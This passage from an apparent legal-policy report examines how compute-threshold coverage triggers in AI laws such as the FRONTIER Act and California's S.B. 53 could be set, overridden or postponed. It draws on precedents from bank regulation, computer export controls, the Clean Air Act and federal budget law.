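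An AI law could copy the Basel formula by covering every developer that accounted for at least 2 per cent of the year's training compute. At most 50 developers could qualify. An unusually large run would raise this threshold less than it would raise one pegged to the largest run. If the largest run is 5×10^26 FLOP and takes 15 per cent of the year's total, the same share as Minerva's in 2022, the total is about 3.3×10^27 FLOP and the threshold is 6.7×10^25. One extra run of 5×10^27 would raise the total to 8.3×10^27 and the threshold to 1.7×10^26, a 2.5-fold increase, while a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would rise tenfold.

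But regulators would need to know every large developer's total, and AI developers disclose far less than banks, which publish the figures that go into their scores. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) links to the disclosures of the whole sample, and the Basel Committee (2025) publishes the denominators and each bank's indicators, so any bank can check its own score and its rivals'.

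Banking totals also change slowly enough for old data to be usable. The 2025 list, published on 27 November 2025, uses figures from the end of 2024. If total training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as Kumar and Manning forecast, a total eleven months old would be too low by a factor of about 3.6, and so would a threshold based on it. An AI regulator would have to collect the figures several times a year or project them forward.

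### Computer export limits that had to keep rising

American export controls on powerful computers are the closest precedent in subject matter. The government required a licence to ship computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to countries such as China, India and Russia. Ordinary computers kept getting faster until the rule covered products that anyone could buy. A threshold set at a fixed amount of training compute has the same problem.

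Section 5(g) of the Export Administration Act of 1979, headed "Indexing", allowed but did not require the Secretary of Commerce to write regulations that annually raised the performance levels at which goods were controlled, so that goods would leave the control list as they became obsolete. One criterion was the likely military needs of the controlled countries. If another agency objected to a removal, the Secretary could keep the item under control. The Act lapsed in August 1994, and presidents continued the controls by executive order.

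Presidents raised the limit one decision at a time. In January 1996 the government raised the level below which most exports needed no licence from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS. On 10 January 2001 President Clinton announced his sixth revision in eight years, which set the limit for countries such as China at 85,000 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). A year later the Bush administration raised it to 190,000, according to *Export Controls* (2002) by GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress.

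The export control list had a separate performance threshold, which was raised later. It stood at 28,000 MTOPS until December 2003, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced an increase to 190,000 to match an international agreement from a year earlier. For almost two years before that, the two American thresholds for the same computers had differed by a factor of nearly seven.

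An automatic index would have needed the right growth rate. If the limit of 85,000 MTOPS had doubled every 18 months, a common rule of thumb for computer speed, it would have reached about 135,000 by January 2002, well short of the 190,000 that the administration chose. An index tied to the fastest computer on general sale would have adjusted automatically, but someone would have had to decide which computers were on general sale, and where.

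Presidents moved this threshold at least seven times in nine years, which also weakens the claim that officials will leave a threshold alone unless the statute moves it for them. The more serious criticism was that they did not explain the increases well enough. According to notes in the U.S. Code, a 1997 law required the president to justify each new level to Congress and then observe a waiting period, which Congress later set at 60 days, excluding some adjournments. GAO's *Computer Export Controls* found that the president's July 1999 report did not fully meet the legal requirements. In 2002, GAO concluded that the latest increase needed more thorough analysis because the justification focused on how widely available such computers were. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found the explanation incomplete.

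Availability is a good reason to drop an export control, since a licence achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere, but it does not show that the machine is harmless. A coverage trigger in an AI law would also depend only on availability.

As far as the record shows, relaxing the limits did not by itself let dangerous sales through. GAO (1998) reported that after the 1996 revision, computers went to China and Russia without licenses, including 17 sent to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Those 17 sales were illegal even under the looser rule, so they are better evidence of weak enforcement than of a threshold set too high.

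Government experts and industry representatives eventually told GAO that MTOPS was outdated and would not be a valid basis for licensing even if the president raised the thresholds. It did not reflect new processor designs or account for clustering, in which a buyer connects many uncontrolled computers to get the performance of a controlled one. A technical advisory committee examined three alternative measures, but none solved the clustering problem. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a new formula, "adjusted peak performance" (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006).

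Clustering weakened the MTOPS limit on computer speed much as distillation weakens a training-compute threshold. An automatic clause would have kept raising the limit on schedule even as MTOPS became a less useful measure. An AI threshold pegged to the largest training run carries the same risk, so someone would need the authority to replace the measure as well as the figure.

### Which facts were easy to count

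| Rule | What someone had to establish | Who held the figures | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric-vehicle credit | One manufacturer's sales | The manufacturer | The size of the limit |
| Cable price regulation | Rivals' share of households in each franchise area | Rival providers | Who had to prove it |
| 70/70 test | Subscribers as a share of homes that cable reached | Thousands of cable systems | Whose estimate to use |
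| Systemically important banks | Each bank's share of the sample's total | The banks, in public disclosures | The effect of rivals on a bank's score |
| Computer exports | The speed of a computer | The exporter | Whether speed was still the right measure |

Car sales and bank balance sheets were easy to count because each company already kept the figures, had to report them on a schedule, and knew that others could check them. Cable figures were harder to count because an operator needed its rivals' data, or because many small systems had never recorded what the FCC wanted. A count of AI models would be more like the cable cases, because no developer can see its competitors' training compute. Regular reports from every large developer would make it more like the bank list. But they would not help with the problem that led to the failure of MTOPS, because exporters could calculate a computer's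 MTOPS correctly long after the figure had stopped being a good measure of what a buyer could do with the machine.

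## Whether regulators or legislators can override the trigger

An official who can replace a failing measure can use that power to keep duties in force after a trigger should have ended them. How easily depends mainly on whether the trigger is in a regulation, which the agency that issued it can rewrite, or in a statute, which only a new statute can change.

| Actor | Trigger in a statute | Trigger in the agency's own regulation |
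|---|---|---|
| Agency | Must apply it, but may control the count, the definitions and the timing | Can amend or repeal it with a new regulation and stated reasons |
| Legislature | Can postpone, change or repeal it with a new law | Can override it with a law |
| Courts | Can interpret it, strike it down or order a late count | Can do the same, and can cancel a change that the agency failed to justify |

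A trigger in a regulation does little to bind the agency that wrote it. The Commerce Department abandoned the self-adjusting threshold in its AI Diffusion rule about four months after issuing it. Changing a regulation usually takes more work than that, because federal law normally requires agencies to publish a proposal, take comments and explain the final decision. The FRONTIER Act would require this procedure for every regulation under it. The procedure delays a change by months, and an agency with an urgent reason can often skip the comments.

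### A threshold that the agency could not raise

The Clean Air Act requires factories and power plants to get permits if they could emit more than 100 or 250 tons a year of certain pollutants. Those thresholds suit pollutants such as soot, but even modest buildings emit far more carbon dioxide than that. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that the permit requirements covered greenhouse gases, it estimated that construction permit applications would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, and the number of sources needing operating permits from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million.

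The EPA set a new threshold of 100,000 tons a year for greenhouse gases. In June 2014 the Supreme Court rejected it in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*, holding that an agency has no power to revise "clear statutory terms that turn out not to work in practice".

The Court dealt with the large number of permits by reading the statute more narrowly. According to ELR's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), it reasoned that Congress had designed the permit programmes for "a relative handful of large sources", so a source could not need a permit because of its greenhouse gases alone. According to LexBlog, sources that needed a permit anyway could still have to limit their greenhouse gases if they emitted more than a trivial amount.

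An official applying a statute that fixed the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, with no power to revise it, would be in the EPA's position. If 300 developers qualified, the official could not raise the threshold to 10^27 to make the work manageable. A developer could ask a court to narrow a term such as "foundation model", but the argument from absurd results would be weaker than it was in 2014 because the increase is smaller. Kumar and Manning's median count above 10^26 FLOP grows about twelvefold in three years, from 7 to 81, while the EPA faced a roughly 400-fold increase in operating permits.

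Officials can also decline to enforce a rule they find too broad, which the Court distinguished from the EPA's attempt to change what the law required. Non-enforcement gives developers limited protection, because someone else may be able to enforce the rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opt in could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

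By the same reasoning, an agency could not change a coverage cap from 50 models to 100. But the word "model" is much more open to interpretation than the number 50, and reinterpreting the word could have the same effect as changing the cap.

### Powers to revise in California and in the FRONTIER Act

An earlier version of California's S.B. 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, a power of the kind the EPA lacked. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of that power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, along with dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must instead recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer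 and a large frontier developer, and only the Legislature can act on its recommendations. The first are due by 1 January 2027.

An ordinary California statute takes effect on 1 January of the following year, so a change recommended on that date would normally apply from January 2028 at the earliest. In Kumar and Manning's median projection, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP rises from 24 to 47 in the meantime. A two-thirds vote in both houses can bring a law into force at once, but legislators are unlikely to use that power for a dispute over which companies to exempt.

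The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise thresholds but not lower them. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives directs this official to aim at developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo recommend this sort of purpose clause for keeping updates within bounds, in the Institute for Law & AI's comments to California's expert group.

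The bill also lists advances in algorithmic efficiency among the factors to consider, although these are a reason to lower the threshold. In the earlier example of a dangerous model first trained in January 2027, a developer could match it with less than 10^26 FLOP from about the middle of 2029. The Under Secretary would have to consider this change but could not lower the threshold in response. If a coverage trigger were added to this bill, the Under Secretary also could not reverse an automatic increase that went too far.

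The Under Secretary could change the burden on covered companies without changing the threshold. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to define when a change to a model is substantial enough to require a new transparency report. A broader definition would require more reports from the same companies. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year.

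Careless drafting could also put the power in doubt. The clause on thresholds refers to lettered subsections of the definitions, such as "subsection (l)", but the July text numbers the definitions. A court would probably read "l", the twelfth letter, as referring to the twelfth definition, but a company that stood to lose an exemption could still dispute that reading.

The online post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line among the definitions creates the Under Secretary's post. The Secretary of Commerce would fill it without Senate confirmation. An earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 for the body that would have done much of this work, but the July bill authorises no money for the new office. Such an office could easily publish a count late unintentionally.

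### Who may certify the number

Congress has tried to keep a trigger out of the hands of officials with an interest in the result. The 1985 deficit law known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings set a maximum federal deficit for each year from 1986, falling to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the maximum by more than a set margin, spending cuts followed automatically. The president's budget office and Congress's budget office estimated the deficit. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, reviewed their figures and determined the cuts, and the president had to order them.

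The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* on 7 July 1986, with seven of the nine justices agreeing with the result. It held that Congress may not keep the power to remove an officer who carries out executive functions, and Congress can remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution. Seventeen days later, Comptroller General Bowsher told a House committee that his office could no longer carry out its part in the cuts (*The Supreme Court's Ruling in Bowsher v. Synar*, 1986).

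A legislator who distrusted the Commerce Department might want GAO to certify the number of AI developers, but the ruling would bar this if the certification itself ended or restored duties. GAO may still count developers. The FRONTIER Act would have it report every year on the market for independent evaluators, which doesn't raise this problem because the report would have no automatic effect. Congress could not give the decision to one of its committees either. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), it can change people's legal duties only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president.

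The remaining options are an executive officer or a clause that takes effect without anyone's decision. The FRONTIER Act could support the second, because it would require large frontier developers to register with the Under Secretary, who would keep a public list. A trigger could take effect when the list reached a set length. Anyone could check it, and no official would have to estimate a competitor's compute. But companies that failed to register would be missing from the list, so the duties would last longer than the drafters intended. The Under Secretary could also be slow to add names, unless the law counted companies from the day they filed.

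Gramm-Rudman-Hollings also had a fallback in case a court struck down the Comptroller General's role. The figures would go to a joint committee, and Congress would have to approve the cuts by an ordinary vote. Congress used this procedure to reapprove the 1986 cuts within weeks of the court ruling. A coverage trigger needs a similar provision. Without one, a court that finds the certifying officer's role unlawful must guess whether the legislature wanted the duties to survive without the trigger.

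### Changing what counts

An agency that wants to avoid the cap can change how it counts models without changing the cap itself. Using Epoch AI's 2025 data, an official could defend a count of 9, 33 or 55 models above 10^25 FLOP, depending on how certain each estimate had to be, and only the count of 55 exceeds a cap of 50.

Developers' best protection is a right to sue over the count of covered developers. Since 2024 federal courts have decided for themselves what a statute's words mean, so a judge would settle whether an adapted version of a model counts as a separate model. Judges still defer more to agencies on technical findings. Drafters can limit that deference by specifying in the statute which method the agency must use, such as the one in force a year before each count.

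A frozen method can cause harm if the technology changes suddenly. If a new way of training made dangerous models possible with a kind of computation that the method left out, the count would miss those models, and the duties on them might not apply until the year ended or Congress acted. Freezing the method only for the cap, and letting the agency update it for deciding who owes duties, would avoid most of the harm.

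If a developer sued during an emergency, a judge could suspend the duties while the case went on. The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem for its emergency orders, which let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer can seek an expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and a single federal trial court in Washington has jurisdiction. A coverage trigger could use the same procedure and keep the duties in force until that court ruled.

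Giving developers a right to sue would correct only one kind of mistake, keeping the duties in force too long. In the Clean Air Act litigation, the appeals court held that the challengers could not contest the EPA's 100,000-ton rule because it relaxed their duties and so did not injure them, according to extracts from the opinion that the North Carolina Office of Administrative Hearings published. A developer that still has to pay for audits after the count passes 50 has a clear injury. People who think an agency ended the duties too early would struggle to show an injury before an accident happened, and Congress cannot waive that requirement in federal court. If the legislature wants both kinds of mistake corrected, it needs a plaintiff with a real stake, perhaps a state that loses safety reports it was entitled to receive.

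### Publishing late or not at all

Under the median projection, the illustrative clause would end the duties on 28 August 2028, but only if the Secretary publishes the count that March. A Secretary who published nothing until March 2029 would extend the duties by a year without disputing any model in the count. Developers could ask a court to order the count, since federal law lets courts compel an agency to do what a statute requires. But judges often give a late agency more time, and the case could take most of the year.

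A deadline with an automatic consequence removes the Secretary's reason to delay. The clause could require the Secretary to issue the number by 1 March each year and specify what happens if the Secretary does not. Congress took this approach in its 1984 amendments to the hazardous-waste law. If the EPA had not decided by May 1990 how companies must treat a listed waste, the law would ban its disposal on land. The agency finished its last group of rules as the deadline arrived.

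The 1984 default put pressure on both sides, because industry feared the ban and so wanted the agency to finish. Defaults for an AI trigger would be less balanced. If the duties ended whenever the Secretary missed the date, developers would gain from withholding their figures, and an agency without a budget could end a safety law by falling behind. If the duties continued, a reluctant Secretary could delay the count indefinitely. One compromise would be to use the number of developers on the public register whenever the official count was missing.

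The drawback of a fixed date is that the duties end regardless of events. If a model helped someone release a pathogen in August 2028, the duties would still end on the 28th unless Congress passed a law first. Congress works slowly on this subject. The FRONTIER Act had been in the House for 135 days by 5 December 2026.

### Naming developers one at a time

An agency may not need the statute's general duties if it can impose similar ones on a single company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department did this to Anthropic under export-control law. A letter from Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could access the Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

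Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the likely legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but never one this broad. The department did not publish the letter or explain why it chose one developer. Six days later, Rep. Liccardo called the directive a significant new use of export controls in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

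S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require a review. Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Commerce did not need a compute threshold or a developer count for any of this. A coverage trigger in a separate AI statute would not have affected its actions, even if the trigger had already ended every developer's ordinary duties. The informal arrangements that followed are even harder to limit, because a cap cannot be applied without knowing what they cover. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system whose framework the administration had not published by October, so outsiders could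 not tell which models it covered.

A statute can limit emergency restrictions by requiring a single procedure for them. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. Congress would receive every order. But an official who cited a different ground, such as foreign access to sensitive technology, could argue that the limit did not apply, and a court would have to decide whether that ground was a pretext.

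A coverage trigger could also weaken this emergency power by accident. The power applies to frontier models, which the bill defines by the compute threshold. Suppose a trigger raised the threshold to 4×10^26 FLOP in February 2028. The model in the earlier example, which uses 1.7×10^26 FLOP to match a dangerous predecessor in December 2028, would then fall outside both the emergency power and the ordinary duties. The exclusivity clause would not cover it either, so officials would have to rely on private letters again. A drafter can prevent this by letting the trigger change only the audit and reporting duties and keeping the emergency threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

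### Reissuing the duties under another law

After a lapse, an agency could try to write the same duties into a regulation under a broader statute. The 2014 permit decision is also an obstacle to this, because the Court said it expects Congress to "speak clearly" when giving an agency decisions of vast economic and political significance. Leiter (2014), in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*, criticised the opinion for inventing an interpretive presumption, but the Court has since regularly applied the principle when reviewing major regulations. An old consumer-protection or defence statute would be a doubtful basis for safety audits across the AI industry. It might still support a smaller rule, such as a duty to report incidents to the government.

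Congress could go further and bar an agency from reissuing a rule without new legislation. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, when Congress disapproves a regulation, the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same" form unless a later law authorises it. The meaning of "substantially the same" is open to argument. In 2017 Congress disapproved a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on oil and mining companies' payments to governments, and the Commission adopted a looser version in 2020 because another statute still required a rule.

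A bar on reissuing lapsed rules does the most damage in an emergency, when officials need the other legal routes it closes. For example, it could stop them from requiring companies to report stolen model weights because the lapsed law had contained that duty. Limiting the bar to the audit and reporting duties, and exempting temporary orders, would reduce this harm. Companies could no longer count on a complete end to regulation, but any unexpected rule would come from a temporary order.

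State legislatures could also bring the duties back, unless federal law stops them. The FRONTIER Act would prohibit states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If a coverage trigger ended the federal duties but left that prohibition in place, no government in the United States could require a safety report until Congress voted again. Ending the prohibition along with the federal duties would avoid this gap. It would also give developers a reason to prefer narrowing to a lapse, since a lapse would expose them to regulation by fifty state legislatures.

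### How often Congress has postponed its own triggers

No statute can stop a later legislature from changing it. Congress twice retreated from the targets in the deficit law. In a September 1987 law, it moved the target date for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993, raised the 1990 deficit target from $36 billion to $100 billion, and gave the president's budget office the final say over the figures. The deficit law did not prevent an actual 1990 deficit of about $221 billion, partly because the trigger depended on forecasts. In November 1990 Congress replaced the fixed targets with limits on spending.

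Congress repeatedly overrode automatic cuts to the fees that Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, paid doctors. Under a 1997 law, these fees would fall if total spending on doctors' services outgrew a target linked to the economy. The formula cut fees by about 5 per cent in 2002, but Congress passed 17 short-term laws between 2003 and 2014 to block or replace later cuts. It mostly did not write off the accumulated overspending, so each delay tended to make the next cut larger. When Congress repealed the formula in April 2015, doctors faced a cut of about 21 per cent.

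Freezing a relative threshold could build up a similar backlog. Suppose a peg sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 and Congress freezes it there for two years. If the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, the pegged threshold would have reached about 1.7×10^27 by the end of 2028. When the freeze ended, the threshold would jump 17-fold in one day. On Kumar and Manning's median projection, about 60 of the 81 models above the old threshold would drop out of coverage at once. A cautious legislature would be tempted to extend the freeze, as Congress kept doing with doctors' fees. Limiting how fast the threshold could rise after a freeze would prevent the jump.

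Congress would probably be less likely to override a clause that ends AI developers' duties than the deficit and Medicare triggers or the cap on electric-vehicle credits. The deficit and Medicare triggers hurt groups that noticed immediately and knew whom to lobby, and carmakers had a clear reason to ask Congress to remove the cap. A lapse of safety duties would hurt the general public, most of whom would never hear of it, while the companies it freed would lobby to keep it. Some of those companies might instead oppose the lapse, since Anthropic supports duties of this kind and large developers can gain from rules that burden their rivals. Restoring the duties would still require a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

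### How hard the override should be

Arnold and Bernardo regard updating as perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because thresholds go out of date by default and can end up covering too much, too little or both. A trigger addresses only the first problem. If officials cannot override it, legislators must correctly predict, years in advance, that a rising number of covered developers will mean the threshold is too low.

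Legislators who fear that an agency will expand its reach have a serious argument for a trigger that officials cannot override, and they may refuse to pass any duties without firm limits. California's experience suggests that this fear matters politically, since opposition to S.B. 53 led its sponsors to give up the Attorney General's power. A hard trigger could win votes for stronger duties while the rules cover few developers. Companies could also plan investments around it, which they cannot do if an official can cancel it in any month.

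Wrongly lifting the duties could still cost far more than wrongly keeping them. Suppose 51 models come from about 19 developers and compliance costs each developer $5 million a year, the illustrative figure used earlier. A year of unnecessary duties would then cost about $95 million. The duties would be worth that cost if they cut the yearly chance of a disaster causing $100 billion in damage by a tenth of a percentage point. For a disaster causing $1 billion in damage, the bill's minimum for a catastrophe measured in property damage, they would have to cut the chance by nearly ten points. The case for flexibility is therefore much stronger for duties that might prevent a very large disaster, such as protecting model weights, than for periodic reports.

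As a compromise, an official could have the power to raise or lower the threshold by at most half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year, with notice and published reasons. That would let the threshold keep up with most of a year's growth in the largest runs, which is a factor of 4.1, and would prevent a sudden tenfold change in the threshold, whether to expand coverage or to exempt developers.

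For a coverage trigger, the equivalent is a brake that expires. An illustrative version could borrow its terms from the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders:

> The Secretary may postpone the end of the duties for 90 days if the Secretary finds in writing that ending them would create an imminent catastrophic risk. Each renewal requires a new finding.

If the duties are due to end on 28 August 2028, one postponement would extend them to 26 November. The dangerous model in the earlier example arrives in December, so the Secretary would have to renew the postponement before anyone had tested the model. Requiring an "imminent" risk may be too strict for that decision. In November, an official who knew from an advance notice that the training run was under way could find a serious risk, but might have to wait for the finished model to prove that the risk was imminent.
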